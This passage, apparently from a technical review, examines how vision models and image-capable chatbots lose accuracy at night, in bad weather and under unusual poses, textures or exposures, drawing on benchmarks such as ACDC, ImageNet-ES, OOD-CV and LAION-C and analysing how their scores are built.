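Recent papers report the same weakness. *LiDSeg* (2026), a network that adapts haze-removal methods, scored 55% to 56% at night, its worst condition. According to the paper, fog, rain and snow scatter and dim light by roughly the same proportion in every colour channel, so a network can largely compensate with one kind of adjustment. A night street has unlit walls next to bright lamps, which one adjustment can't fix.

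Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, adapted a DINOv3 network from Cityscapes to ACDC without ACDC's labels. Their method takes patches that the network labels confidently and pastes them over uncertain patches of the same class in the same picture, then trains the network to give the same answer as before. The adapted network scored 75.7% over all conditions. The best method of this kind in the 2021 paper scored 45.7%, and HRNet scored 75.0% when trained on all of ACDC's training labels.

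Web-trained networks have raised the total a great deal, but Li and colleagues write that even DINOv3 still sometimes misses a snow-covered pavement or mixes up sky, trees and buildings on a dark night. They point out that far fewer of DINOv3's training pictures were taken in bad weather than in good. In FOCUS, however, CLIP lost no accuracy at night. Naming the main object in a photograph is much easier than finding the edge of a dark building against a dark sky, and photographers who upload a night picture have usually made sure that its subject is visible.

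### What the night score is made of

An average over 19 classes can hide which objects a network misses. The ACDC team trained DeepLabv3+, another convolutional network, separately on each condition and scored each class. Night had the lowest average score, 59.2%, but the score for people was 67.4% at night and only 53.5% in fog. Bicycles also scored lower in fog than at night. The team suggests that fog lowers the contrast of distant objects, which already cover few pixels. An engineer whose main concern is detecting pedestrians might therefore worry more about fog than night, at least with a network of that generation.

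Scores for road and pavement were lowest in snow, probably because they look alike when covered. Buildings, trees, traffic signs and sky were hardest at night, when they are often dark.

A single class can also shift the mean score. DeepLabv3+ scored 8.3% on trucks at night and 62% to 69% in the other conditions. Each of the 19 classes has equal weight in the mean, however rare it is, so a truck score of 66% would have raised the night mean by 3 points. There may have been few trucks on the road at night.

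Nearly half of the gap between DeepLabv3+'s night score and its scores in the other conditions comes from areas that annotators couldn't label with certainty from the night picture alone. The team marked every pixel whose label the annotators had changed after looking at the clear picture and the video. They then calculated what DeepLabv3+ would score if it left exactly those pixels unlabelled and got credit for doing so. The night score rose from 59.2% to 67.1%, the fog score by 4.4 points, and the rain and snow scores by 1.5 each. This reduced the gap between night and the average of the other three conditions from 11.7 points to 6.3.

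That seems a fair reason to judge a network less harshly, but not to trust it more at night. This calculation used the annotators' marks to decide when the network would decline. When the team used DeepLabv3+'s own confidence instead, its night score stayed about the same and its other scores fell.

### Fog scores higher than clear weather

The 2021 edition of ACDC had labels only for the bad-weather pictures, so researchers couldn't use it to compare a network's results on those pictures and their matching clear ones. The team later extended the dataset, which let Shapiro and colleagues score Rein on clear pictures too. Trained on Cityscapes and ACDC's clear pictures, Rein scored 78.6% on clear pictures, 57.8% at night and 83.5% in fog.

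Shapiro and colleagues also tested a detector, EVA-02, after training it on all of ACDC's conditions. Its average precision was 53.0 in fog, 47.0 in snow, 36.1 in rain, 32.3 in clear weather and 25.6 at night. The detector scored higher in fog than in clear weather, even though fog doesn't make streets easier to see. Shapiro and colleagues describe the fog scores as unexpectedly high.

A likely explanation is that the comparison doesn't match each fog picture with its clear partner. The clear score averages over clear pictures from all the routes, while the fog score covers only the places where the team found fog. If those were quieter country roads with fewer objects to find, fog would look easy. The labelling could add to this. Annotators may have left distant cars that the fog hides completely out of the test, because those cars had moved on and don't appear in the clear partner either.

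Scoring each foggy picture against its own clear partner would remove the difference in routes, and would take little work because the partners already exist. Until someone publishes that comparison, ACDC provides good evidence about which condition is hardest on its own streets but a poor estimate of how many points models lose to fog or rain. The night result is more reliable, because a gap of 21 points in the opposite direction from the fog result is hard to attribute to quiet roads.

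Comparisons with Cityscapes are even less reliable as a measure of weather. DeepLabv3+ scored 45.7% in fog when trained on Cityscapes, 68.7% when trained on ACDC's fog pictures, and 65.2% when trained on ACDC's rain pictures alone. So the rain pictures gave about 85% of the improvement that the fog pictures did. Rain and fog may have similar effects on a photograph, or the network may mainly have needed practice with this camera and Swiss roads. Probably both are true, but their contributions can't be separated using these pictures.

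Training on night pictures also helped in other conditions more than training on those conditions helped at night. The network trained only on night pictures scored 58.5% in fog, while the one trained only on fog scored 40.7% at night.

### Attempts to close the gap at night

Adding ACDC's night and bad-weather pictures to Rein's training raised its night score by 4.3 points, but that was still almost 17 points below its score in clear conditions.

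Shapiro and colleagues tried to get the same benefit without collecting real night pictures. They used a driving simulator to replay the same traffic in different weather, trained an image generator on the results, and used it to turn clear ACDC photographs into foggy, rainy, snowy and dark ones. Their final training set, which also included ordinary edits to brightness, colour and sharpness, raised the night score by 2.7 points. The ordinary edits alone raised it by 2.8. The generated pictures gave a larger gain in clear weather, of 3.2 points, than in fog, rain or snow. (The paper also claims 78.57% on the bad-weather test pictures. That is exactly the score in its results table for the network on clear validation pictures before the new training, so it may be a copying mistake.)

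Other methods adjust the network while it runs, using the unlabelled pictures it receives. The best one in the survey's table raised SegFormer's night score from 40.3% to 44.2%. Two well-known methods lowered its score in every condition, because they were designed for a component that SegFormer doesn't have.

### Other sets sorted by hazard

Of the datasets that Sakaridis and colleagues compared, the older Dark Zurich is the most similar to ACDC because it has 201 labelled night pictures with daytime counterparts. Shapiro and colleagues used a simulator, which gives more closely matched pairs because the same cars are in the same places in both versions. They note that this is practically impossible with real recordings.

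Other sets label hazards without retaking the picture. WildDash 2, a set of driving scenes, reports how much a network's score falls for each of ten road hazards, including some that ACDC doesn't separate, such as overexposure and lens distortion. According to the ACDC paper, the first WildDash had 226 labelled pictures of adverse conditions, of which only 10 showed fog and 13 showed rain, and none had a matching picture in normal conditions. Without matching pictures, the drop in score for a hazard also reflects the places where that hazard tends to occur.

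DeepFashion Remixed, which Hendrycks and colleagues published together with ImageNet-R, is an early set of this type for everyday photographs. They sorted photographs of clothes by the garment's size in the picture, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint and the camera's zoom, then changed one of these factors at a time between training and testing. The four factors aren't independent, because zooming in also makes a garment larger in the picture and may cut part of it off. The garments themselves also differ from group to group.

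Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStressBench*, apply the idea to current chatbots that accept images, using about 7,200 examples aimed at robotics. They sort the difficulties into material, viewpoint, lighting and geometry, with 16 narrower types. All 16 chatbots they tested did worse on pictures that were too dark throughout than on those with glare in one area. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 41.8% on the dark pictures and 65.9% on those with glare.

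This agrees with the ACDC results on night, but it is weaker evidence. The scores pool photographs the team took, web photographs, pictures from older datasets and pictures altered by an image generator. The questions also differ between types, so the dark pictures may come with harder questions. For some examples, Wu and colleagues compare the same scene and question before and after a change made with an image editor, and the Qwen3.6 models fell from 64.3% to 40.1%. These edited pairs don't show how the models handle a real dark room.

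### ImageNet-ES: photographing pictures on a screen

For ImageNet-ES, the Seoul team put a large screen, a camera and two ceiling lamps in a completely dark room so that they could control the light. They displayed 2,000 validation photographs from Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, one at a time on the screen. The camera photographed each one many times, with the lamps on and off.

The team varied three settings, all of which change the brightness of a photograph but have different side effects.

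- ISO sets how strongly the camera amplifies the light it receives, and a high value adds noise.
- Shutter speed is the time for which the sensor collects light. Slow speeds blur anything that moves.
- Aperture is the size of the lens opening. A wide opening keeps only part of the scene in focus.

The test half of the dataset uses three values of each, which makes 27 combinations, and the validation half uses four, which makes 64. The camera also took five pictures of each image in each light with automatic exposure. The team took 202,000 photographs in total and cropped each one to the screen. Three people then checked that the captures matched the original image.

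This is the tightest pairing in any of the datasets so far, because the object, pose, background and framing are identical in every version. The test half has 64,000 captures but only 1,000 distinct images, so an accuracy near 60% still has a standard error of about 1.5 points from sampling the images.

ResNet-50 labelled 86.3% of the original images correctly, but only 32.2% of the automatic exposures. It averaged 50.2% over the 27 manual combinations, and the single best combination, chosen with hindsight, gave 80.1%. Eight of the eleven networks did worse with automatic exposure than with the average manual setting. The team attributes this to automatic exposure being designed to produce images people find pleasing, which differ from the images networks need. The unusual room may also have contributed, because a camera that balances a bright screen against dark surroundings can wash out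 the screen.

The average over all manual settings depends on which values were chosen and is not a measure of everyday conditions. Exposure increases about 160,000-fold from the darkest combination of settings to the brightest, so some captures are bound to be nearly black or nearly white.

With automatic exposure, switching the lamps made a difference of only 2.4 to 4.4 points across the networks compared. With a fixed manual setting, the difference could reach 18.2 points. The effect of light therefore depends on how the camera responds to it, so no single number can describe the effect of light alone.

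### Training on edited pictures and on real captures

The team also tested whether augmentation helps by retraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with and without digital edits. Adding two strong methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, to basic colour edits raised accuracy from 51.7% to 57.4% on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial noise, blur and similar damage. On ImageNet-ES, it fell slightly, from 50.4% to 49.1%.

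Replacing half of the training images with real captures from the validation half of ImageNet-ES worked better. With no colour edits, accuracy on the ImageNet-ES test rose from 49.6% to 55.8%, while accuracy on ImageNet-C rose by less than a point. Digital edits evidently don't reproduce what a camera does to a badly exposed scene. The gain from real captures is probably somewhat inflated, though, because the training and test captures came from the same camera, screen and room.

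### Light that falls on the object

The room's light never falls on the objects in ImageNet-ES, so its team suggested using real objects or printed photographs instead. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) followed up with ImageNet-ES Diverse in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*. They photographed 1,000 images under six lamp arrangements, with the same 27 manual settings and five automatic exposures, for a total of 192,000 captures. According to *Measurement Plasticity*, they photographed prints of the images, which reflect the room's light.

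The table shows accuracy in per cent on the original images and on automatic exposures of each kind. OpenCLIP is a public version of CLIP, here trained on LAION-2B, and DINOv2 is the predecessor of DINOv3.

| Network | Parameters | Original images | Screen (ImageNet-ES) | Prints (Diverse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 86.0 | 32.1 | 17.6 |
| SwinV2-B | 88 million | 91.9 | 60.0 | 30.8 |
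| OpenCLIP, base | 87 million | 94.3 | 66.1 | 38.8 |
| DINOv2, base | 90 million | 93.6 | 74.5 | 44.5 |
| DINOv2, giant | 1.1 billion | 94.7 | 84.3 | 62.8 |

Every network lost far more accuracy on the prints than on the screen. The largest DINOv2 dropped 10 points on the screen and 32 on the prints, so much of the difficulty didn't show up on the screen. However, some of the six lighting arrangements are very uneven and dim, and they aren't weighted by how often people encounter them.

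SwinV2-B, trained on ImageNet, is about the same size as the base OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models, which were trained on web images. All three score within 2.4 points of one another on the original images. These similarities make their drops easier to compare than the error ratios of CLIP and supervised models in ImageNet-X. On the screen, SwinV2-B lost 32 points, OpenCLIP 28 and DINOv2 19. On the prints, they lost 61, 56 and 49. Web training seems to help with bad exposure, and DINOv2's lead is too large to be chance, but none of the three comes close to handling it.

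Prints are still flat, so they can't cast shadows on themselves or have one dark side as a real mug would, and each image already includes the lighting from the original photo. ImageNet-ES Diverse therefore tests how a camera records a printed picture of an object under unusual lighting. This is closer to photographing a real object than using a screen is, but not the same.

### Adjusting the camera instead of the network

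If the best camera setting recovers most of the lost accuracy, an engineer could change the setting instead of the network. But the setting has to be chosen without knowing the right label. The ImageNet-ES team compared several methods for detecting pictures unlike the training data, and found that one of the oldest, a network's own confidence in its answer, tracked its accuracy better than newer ones.

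Baek and colleagues built a method called Lens on this finding. The camera takes several pictures of the same scene with different settings, the network classifies them all, and Lens keeps the picture on which the network is most confident. Averaged over 12 networks, this raised accuracy from 59.8% to 85.6% on the screen captures and from 34.2% to 59.8% on the prints. On the screen captures, EfficientNet-B3, with 12 million parameters, scored 83.5% with Lens, and a version of OpenCLIP with 632 million parameters scored 79.0% with automatic exposure. In that comparison, the small network had 27 pictures to choose from, while the large one had a single picture at a time. With Lens, the large one scored 93.0%.

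Baek and colleagues also report the accuracy of an ideal chooser, which always finds a setting that works if there is one. It scored 95.4% on the screen captures, above the 90.7% the networks averaged on the original images. A network that is unsure between two dog breeds may get the right one on at least one of 27 slightly different pictures, so repeated guessing accounts for part of the chooser's score.

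Some of the pictures that Lens chose looked too dark or too bright to people. In three lighting arrangements, a ResNet-50 scored 64% to 67% on them, compared with 20% to 49% on pictures taken with automatic or human-chosen settings. A camera tuned for people is therefore a poor default for a network, though it's unclear how far this holds beyond the one room and camera tested.

Baek and colleagues acknowledge that relying on confidence can fail, because a network can be confident and wrong. *Measurement Plasticity* tries to avoid this by choosing several captures instead of one. It compares the numbers that a CLIP network computes for each capture with typical values for ImageNet photographs, and keeps the closest captures. The network then classifies altered copies of them, discards its least certain answers and takes a vote. On the screen captures, CLIP scored 49.0% with automatic exposure,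 82.5% with Lens and 87.9% with this method, about the same as its 87.6% on the original images. On the prints, the figures were 37.7%, 61.1% and 67.3%. Methods that adapt CLIP's processing after an automatic exposure cannot recover detail from washed-out areas of a photograph, and the best of them scored only 58.2% on the screen captures.

Capturing 27 settings takes 2.41 seconds. Choosing only the 18 quickest cuts this to 0.16 seconds. With those settings, a small network, EfficientNet-B0, lost no accuracy on the screen captures, but on the prints its accuracy fell from 39.6% to 31.4%, probably because quick settings let in little light and prints, unlike screens, don't emit any. Baek and colleagues suggest self-driving cars as one use for Lens, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 33 metres in 2.41 seconds, so the scene would change between the first picture and the last. *Measurement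 Plasticity* recommends its own method for still scenes, such as inspection, surveillance cameras and surgery.

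## What factor scores show about web-trained models that a total hides

In this invented example, two models each label 1,000 photographs for each of OOD-CV's five original factors, and the table gives the percentage they get right.

| | Shape | Pose | Texture | Context | Weather | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 62 | 88 | 88 | 92 | 80 |
| Model B | 90 | 92 | 74 | 76 | 68 | 80 |

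A company that films winter motorways would do better with model A, and an insurer that sorts photographs of overturned cars would do better with model B, but the total score in the last column gives neither a basis for choosing.

Something similar has happened on OOD-CV. *A Bayesian Approach to OOD Robustness in Image Classification* compares methods that adapt a network to unusual pictures without using their labels. After adapting to all the unusual pictures together, CST scored 84.0% and DINE 83.5%. After adapting to the context pictures alone, CST scored 68.7% and DINE 86.7%. The context scores come from separate runs, so they aren't a breakdown of the combined scores. Still, anyone choosing by the combined score would have picked CST, which misclassified nearly a third of the context pictures.

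CST and DINE started from networks trained on ImageNet. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) lists zero-shot scores for two web-trained CLIP models of the same design, ViT-B/32, one trained on OpenAI's own images and the other on LAION-400M. ImageNet-Sketch is a set of drawings of ImageNet's classes.

| Test set | OpenAI's images (%) | LAION-400M (%) |
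|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 31.4 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 69.2 | 73.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 42.3 | 49.4 |
| ObjectNet | 44.1 | 43.9 |
| Average of the five | 50.1 | 50.3 |

The averages are almost identical, but OpenAI's model is 10 points better on ImageNet-A and 7 points worse on drawings. The two networks have the same design and about the same number of training images, so the difference probably comes mostly from what those images show.

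Larger and newer models can differ in the same way. Siméoni and colleagues trained small classifiers on the outputs of DINOv3 and a SigLIP model and tested them on twelve collections of photographs. The scores average 93.0% for DINOv3 and 93.1% for SigLIP (the paper lists 93.7% for SigLIP, which doesn't match its twelve scores). SigLIP was 4 points ahead on SUN (places), and DINOv3 was 4.5 points ahead on Caltech-101 (objects). These collections differ in subject, so the scores don't show how well either model performs on odd poses or bad weather.

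### Why a high ImageNet-A score leaves the question open

ImageNet-A scores rose quickly from about 2% for the ResNet-50, and even OpenAI's small CLIP model, now old, reached 31%. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) described recent models' scores on the out-of-distribution tests of the ImageNet era as saturating. These scores alone don't show that unusual photographs are nearly a solved problem.

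OpenAI's CLIP model scores 10 points higher than the other CLIP model on ImageNet-A, but the benchmark has no factor labels, so the gap doesn't show what the model handles better in those photographs.

### Factor scores on OOD-CV are missing for these models

OOD-CV has the labels that ImageNet-A lacks, but researchers have hardly used them to test web-trained models. Nobody appears to have published a full set of factor scores for CLIP, SigLIP or a DINO model on either edition, although one may exist in the appendix of an unrelated paper. Zhao and colleagues pretrained all their classifiers on ImageNet, and the 2022 contest rules excluded web-trained models.

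Later papers tend to report one average. *NOVUM* (2023) compares a classifier built around 3D models of objects with four ordinary networks fine-tuned on PASCAL3D+. All four networks scored 99.3% or 99.4% on ordinary photographs, but their averages over the factors in OOD-CV ranged from 51% to 64%. The test on ordinary photographs hid this difference, and the averages may hide further differences on individual factors.

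Tu, Cui and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest test of web-trained models on OOD-CV's photographs in *How Many Unicorns Are in This Image?*. They tested 21 chatbots that accept images, most of them built on a CLIP-type image network, without training them on OOD-CV. They asked whether a given object was in the picture and how many there were. The printed examples show whole scenes, not crops.

Every chatbot outside the MiniGPT4 family scored above 95% on the yes-or-no questions, but the correct answer to every question was "yes". The scores therefore don't support Tu and colleagues' conclusion that such models understand unusual pictures well. PandaGPT got 100% of the questions right, but only 2% when the researchers added an imaginary change to each one, such as someone removing the car, that made the correct answer "no". It was probably answering "yes" to nearly everything.

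The counting questions are more informative, but not by much. The correct count was zero for 31.6% of them, so a chatbot that always answered "none" would get that score. Five of the 20 open models scored within a point of it. The best open model, Qwen-VL-Chat, scored 65.6%. GPT-4V scored 71.2%, but its score isn't comparable because it was tested on a small set of questions that the researchers had picked because four other chatbots got them wrong. A wrong count also doesn't always mean that a chatbot failed to recognise the objects, since it can recognise motorbikes and still count three where there are four.

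Tu and colleagues published totals for each type of question but no factor scores, although they had the data. Each factor has 300 to 512 counting questions, and there are 463 more about ordinary photographs. (The paper lists 500 to 712 per factor, but its totals add up only if those figures include 200 yes-or-no questions each.) At 60% accuracy, the standard error for one factor would be 2 to 3 points, small enough to detect a large weakness.

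So the gap between the best and worst factor on OOD-CV is unknown for web-trained models. It can't be estimated from the ResNet-50 results, because the two editions rank the factors differently even for that one network. Other benchmarks suggest the gap may be wide. On FOCUS, CLIP lost nothing at night but 17 points in rain, snow or fog, and on ImageNet-X, texture was the worst factor for the CLIP models tested. But these benchmarks define their factors and collect their images differently, so a weakness on one only hints at a weakness on the others.

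Filling the gap would take little work. CLIP and SigLIP models could label all 7,983 photographs in OOD-CV-v2 zero-shot by choosing among ten class names, once on the crops and once on the whole pictures. DINOv3 would need a small classifier trained on the PASCAL3D+ photographs. Its result would be less comparable because that classifier would learn only from ordinary poses and shapes. Ten classes as distinct as "boat" and "sofa" may be easy for all these models. But even at 97% accuracy, the margin of error on 1,400 photographs is about 0.9 points either way, so a factor 2 points harder than the rest would still be detectable.

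### Unusual in PASCAL3D+, perhaps common on the web

Even with those scores, it would be hard to say what they measured. OOD-CV calls a photograph unusual if nothing like it remains among the PASCAL3D+ training photographs (8,532 in OOD-CV-v2). CLIP learned from 400 million images, so it may have seen many like these. If only one web image in a million showed a bus in bad weather, CLIP's training set would include about 400 of them, compared with 90 in the OOD-CV-v2 test set.

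The team collected photographs through web searches, which makes overlap with a web-trained model's training data more likely. Some of the test photographs may even be in that data. A search for "car+hotdog", one of the team's phrases, mostly returns images that appear online next to those words, and CLIP trains on images with the words that appear next to them. The three annotators who removed look-alikes searched for them only in PASCAL3D+.

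Weather is probably the clearest case. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet-C's artificial corruptions, including its weather effects, and easily found similar pictures. *CNS-Bench* relies on CLIP's familiarity with weather to compare fog, rain and snow separately in OOD-CV, which has a single weather label. It has CLIP match each photograph to a description of the object in rain, in snow, in fog or in none of these. The same method was right nearly every time on the pictures generated for *CNS-Bench*.

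Using CLIP to sort the weather photographs is practical, but the resulting groups wouldn't be suitable for scoring CLIP itself. Any picture in which CLIP failed to detect fog would go into another group, leaving only the fog that CLIP recognises in the fog group. CounterAnimal has a similar flaw because its groups were chosen using a CLIP model.

A model may recognise buses in fog because it generalises well or because it trained on thousands of foggy buses. The reason may not matter to someone buying the model for that task, but it matters in conditions rarer than fog. A model that relies on having trained on similar pictures should do worse as the pictures get rarer, and a buyer could not detect this weakness from a high score on OOD-CV.

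### Deleting look-alikes from CLIP's training data

In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested how much CLIP's performance depends on having seen similar images in training, by deleting training images and training CLIP again. They measured the similarity of two images by running both through a CLIP network and comparing the lists of numbers it produced. A similarity of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction, which usually means that the images have the same content and style.

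A first check suggested that familiarity matters a great deal. CLIP was right on 35% of the ImageNet-Sketch drawings whose closest match in LAION-400M was distant (a similarity of 0.38), and on up to 69% of those with near copies there. LAION-400M had near copies of 3.1% of the drawings, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. But this is only a correlation, and a drawing with many copies online may also be a clear drawing of a popular subject.

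The main experiment had four steps.

1. The team removed duplicates from LAION-400M, which left about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training photographs with captions such as "a photo of a dog".
2. For each picture in a test set, they found the most similar ImageNet training photograph.
3. They deleted every web image that was more similar to the test picture than that photograph was.
4. They trained a new CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on what remained.

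After the third step, no test picture had a closer match in the web collection than in ImageNet. CLIP's advantage over ImageNet networks should have disappeared if it came from look-alikes. The table gives each new model's accuracy on the test set whose look-alikes the team had deleted.

| Test set | Images deleted | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
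| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 50.2 | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 72.9 | 69.5 | −3.4 |
| ObjectNet | 266,025 | 44.0 | 43.7 | −0.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 138,852 | 23.3 | 23.0 | −0.3 |

The CLIP model trained without look-alikes lost accuracy on drawings and renditions but kept most of its advantage. It got 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch. The team estimates that a network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would get about 14%.

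The changes on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet are too small to be meaningful. Even when the team deleted look-alikes of other test sets instead, the score on ImageNet-A varied between 22.7% and 23.5%. Few web images were closer to an ImageNet-A photograph than ImageNet's own photographs were, so there was little to delete. CLIP's scores on these two sets may not depend on look-alikes, or the similarity measure may capture content and style but miss what makes these photographs hard. For example, it may rate two pictures of a kettle as similar even if one is upside down.

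The 2024 follow-up by Mayilvahanan and colleagues had less favorable results for CLIP. The team removed a whole style from the training data instead of individual look-alikes, and CLIP models trained without renditions did much worse on images in that style than models trained on random samples of the same size.

The two results are consistent. In the first experiment, deleting the images closest to a sketch of a dog left plenty of photographs of dogs in the training set, along with sketches of cats, cars and houses, and CLIP could apparently combine the two. In the second, it had almost no sketches of anything to learn from. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) treats these as separate abilities. In compositional generalization, a model has trained on the class and on the kind of picture, but never on the two together. In domain generalization,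 that kind of picture is missing from training altogether.

Most of the test photographs for OOD-CV's factors are probably compositional cases for a web-trained model. The web has photographs of both fog and buses, for example, which is a reason to expect decent scores even on combinations that are rare online. Madan and colleagues' results with toy vehicles are a similar reason for viewpoints. But views from underneath may be rare for every kind of vehicle, which would leave the model less to combine.

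Nobody seems to have run the deletion experiment for pose, texture or weather. It would require a program that can find nearly every foggy picture, or every car seen from below, among hundreds of millions of images. The 2023 paper explains that this is difficult even for sketches, because it is unclear whether a tattoo or a small drawing on a mug should count. It describes the kind of picture in ImageNet-A as even harder to separate. Fog also has borderline cases, such as haze on the horizon, but it seems much easier to identify than pose.

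### LAION-C: distortions chosen to be absent from the web

Li and colleagues instead left the training data alone and set out to make test pictures unlike anything in it. Their benchmark, LAION-C, starts from ImageNet validation photographs, which the team sorted into 16 broad classes such as bird, boat and tool, with 273 photographs in each. They then applied six artificial distortions at five strengths, which gives about 131,000 pictures.

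- Mosaic rebuilds the photograph from tiles, each of which is a small picture of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts horizontal strips of the photograph and its colour channels.
- Vertical Lines redraws it as bent vertical strokes.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with overlapping squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers pastes patches of other images over it.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

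The LAION-C paper gives three kinds of evidence that its pictures are further from web data than ImageNet-C's are. A search of LAION found look-alikes of ImageNet-C's pictures. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the typical features of two sets of images and is 0 if they match, was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, against about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. Models also did much worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C.

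The last argument is weak because the team made LAION-C hard on purpose. They dropped simpler distortions that models handled well, and they set the top strength so that either people or a ViT-B could only guess. A picture cut into vertical strokes also contains less information about the object, so it would be hard even for a model trained on thousands like it.

Nineteen students classified distorted pictures in a total of 11,400 trials. In each trial, they saw a picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The best models matched or beat the best students. If the distortions really are missing from web data, at least some large models can handle unfamiliar pictures about as well as people can, and their robustness doesn't come only from familiarity. People might do better with more time to look.

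LAION-C also separated models that had scored similarly on older tests. Across nine models pretrained on LAION-2B, the standard deviation of scores was about 27 points on LAION-C and about 10 on other common tests. Li and colleagues tested 58 models, plus GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer chatbots have since replaced.

None of this measures pose, shape, texture or weather in real photographs. Stickers and Geometric Shapes hide parts of the object, as in OOD-CV-v2's pasted occlusion, but the others have no real counterpart. This limitation is hard to avoid, because a team that wants pictures of a kind the web lacks has to create them or take them itself. ObjectNet's workers took their own photographs, and before cropping these were still hard for the 2021 CLIP models, which scored about 44%.

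### Whether more training data helps every factor equally

Evidence suggests that a web collection's contents matter more than its size for robustness. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* cites a finding by Fang and colleagues (2022) that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from its training distribution, not from its training objective, its use of text or the size of its training set.

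In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues halved LAION-400M by removing duplicates, and none of their six test scores changed by more than about a point. They then removed another 100 million images, those least similar to the test sets, and a model trained on the remaining 100 million did roughly as well. Dataset size may still matter beyond this range. They also used the test images to choose which training images to keep, which a company couldn't do for conditions it hasn't met yet.

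In the same paper, additional data helped some scores more than others. Adding ImageNet's training photographs enlarged the 200-million-image collection by only about 0.6%. The table shows how the scores changed.

| Test set | Before (%) | With ImageNet added (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 62.1 | 68.7 | +6.5 |
| ImageNetV2 | 54.2 | 59.7 | +5.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 21.7 | 23.3 | +1.7 |
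| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.6 | 50.2 | +1.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 72.6 | 72.9 | +0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 44.8 | 44.0 | −0.8 |

The added photographs helped a lot with ordinary photographs of the same kind but not at all with household objects in odd positions. These results come from single training runs, so changes of a point or less may be chance. Training CLIP on five times as many web images also did little to reduce its dependence on backgrounds in CounterAnimal.

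The choice of training images can affect a model's other abilities without affecting its total score. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) tested how well models detect that a photograph shows something outside their list of classes. Among CLIP models of equal accuracy on ordinary photographs, those trained on OpenAI's images did better than those trained on LAION. Fine-tuning on ImageNet raised CLIP models' accuracy but made some worse at detecting unfamiliar objects. Reports of factor scores for CLIP should therefore include results from both before and after fine-tuning.

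None of these experiments tracked scores on separate factors as the training set grew. To do that, a team could train one network design on random samples of the same web collection, say 50 million, 200 million and 800 million images, and score each model on each OOD-CV factor. The share of errors removed would be a better measure than percentage points gained. If the error rate fell from 20% to 10% on weather and from 40% to 30% on pose, both gains would be 10 points, but half the weather errors would be gone and only a quarter of the pose errors.

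Scores on weather may improve faster than scores on pose as the training data grow, because people who post a photograph of a foggy street often mention the fog but seldom write that they photographed a car from a low angle. If CLIP learns about a factor from captions, it should gain more on weather than on pose, while a DINO model, which trains without captions, should show a smaller difference. Training both kinds of model on the same images would test this. Each of the ViT-B/32 models in the 2023 deletion experiments took several days to train on eight graphics processors, so a study with three dataset sizes and two kinds of training is within reach of a university group, at least up to 200 million images.

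## How cleanly a real photograph can isolate one factor

If a study scored models of several sizes on every factor, the value of each drop in accuracy would depend on how much of it the named factor caused. In the 2022 edition of OOD-CV, a ResNet-50 scored 85.2% on ordinary photographs and 69.2% on those with unusual weather. Weather caused part of that 16-point drop, and its strength depended on which photographs the search engine returned. The rest may come from the mix of objects in the weather photographs, other properties that vary with the weather, and the way the collectors chose their pictures.

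### The class mix in OOD-CV

Of these, only the class mix can be corrected with simple arithmetic. The 573 weather photographs from 2022 include 113 bicycles and 108 aeroplanes but no chairs, dining tables or sofas, because the team had trouble finding furniture in bad weather. The 444 context photographs include 79 aeroplanes and 4 buses. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless compared every factor score with the score on ordinary photographs, which include all ten classes.

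Suppose a network correctly labels 90% of the vehicles and 70% of the furniture in ordinary test photographs, and that a quarter of those photographs show furniture (22% in OOD-CV-v2) and the rest show vehicles. Its ordinary score is then 85%. The weather photographs show only vehicles, so if bad weather had no effect, the network would score 90% on them, and the usual calculation would give a drop of −5 points. If it scored 69%, the calculation would give a drop of 16 points, although its accuracy on vehicles had fallen by 21 points.

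In general, a drop splits into two sums over the classes:

drop = Σ v(c) × [A(c) − F(c)] + Σ [w(c) − v(c)] × A(c)

For each class c, A is the accuracy on ordinary photographs and F is the accuracy on photographs with the unusual factor. The class makes up a share w of the ordinary photographs and a share v of the unusual ones. The left-hand sum is the average loss of accuracy within classes, and the right-hand sum is the contribution of the class mix. In the weather example, the two sums are 21 and −5.

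The next table uses OOD-CV's real context counts from 2022, but all the accuracies are invented.

| Class | Context photographs | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Context accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 79 | 90 | 87 | 3 |
| Bicycle | 78 | 90 | 87 | 3 |
| Train | 70 | 90 | 89 | 1 |
| Sofa | 60 | 70 | 68 | 2 |
| Dining table | 59 | 70 | 68 | 2 |
| Boat | 30 | 90 | 70 | 20 |
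| Motorbike | 27 | 90 | 67 | 23 |
| Car | 20 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Chair | 17 | 70 | 47 | 23 |
| Bus | 4 | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| All photographs together | 444 | 85.0 | 76.8 | 8.2 |
| Each class weighted equally | | 84.0 | 69.3 | 14.7 |

The drop nearly doubles when each class counts equally, because the five most common classes lose almost nothing and supply 78% of the photographs. By the formula, the class mix accounts for only 1.1 of the original 8.2 points. Most of the change therefore comes from measuring the average class instead of the average photograph.

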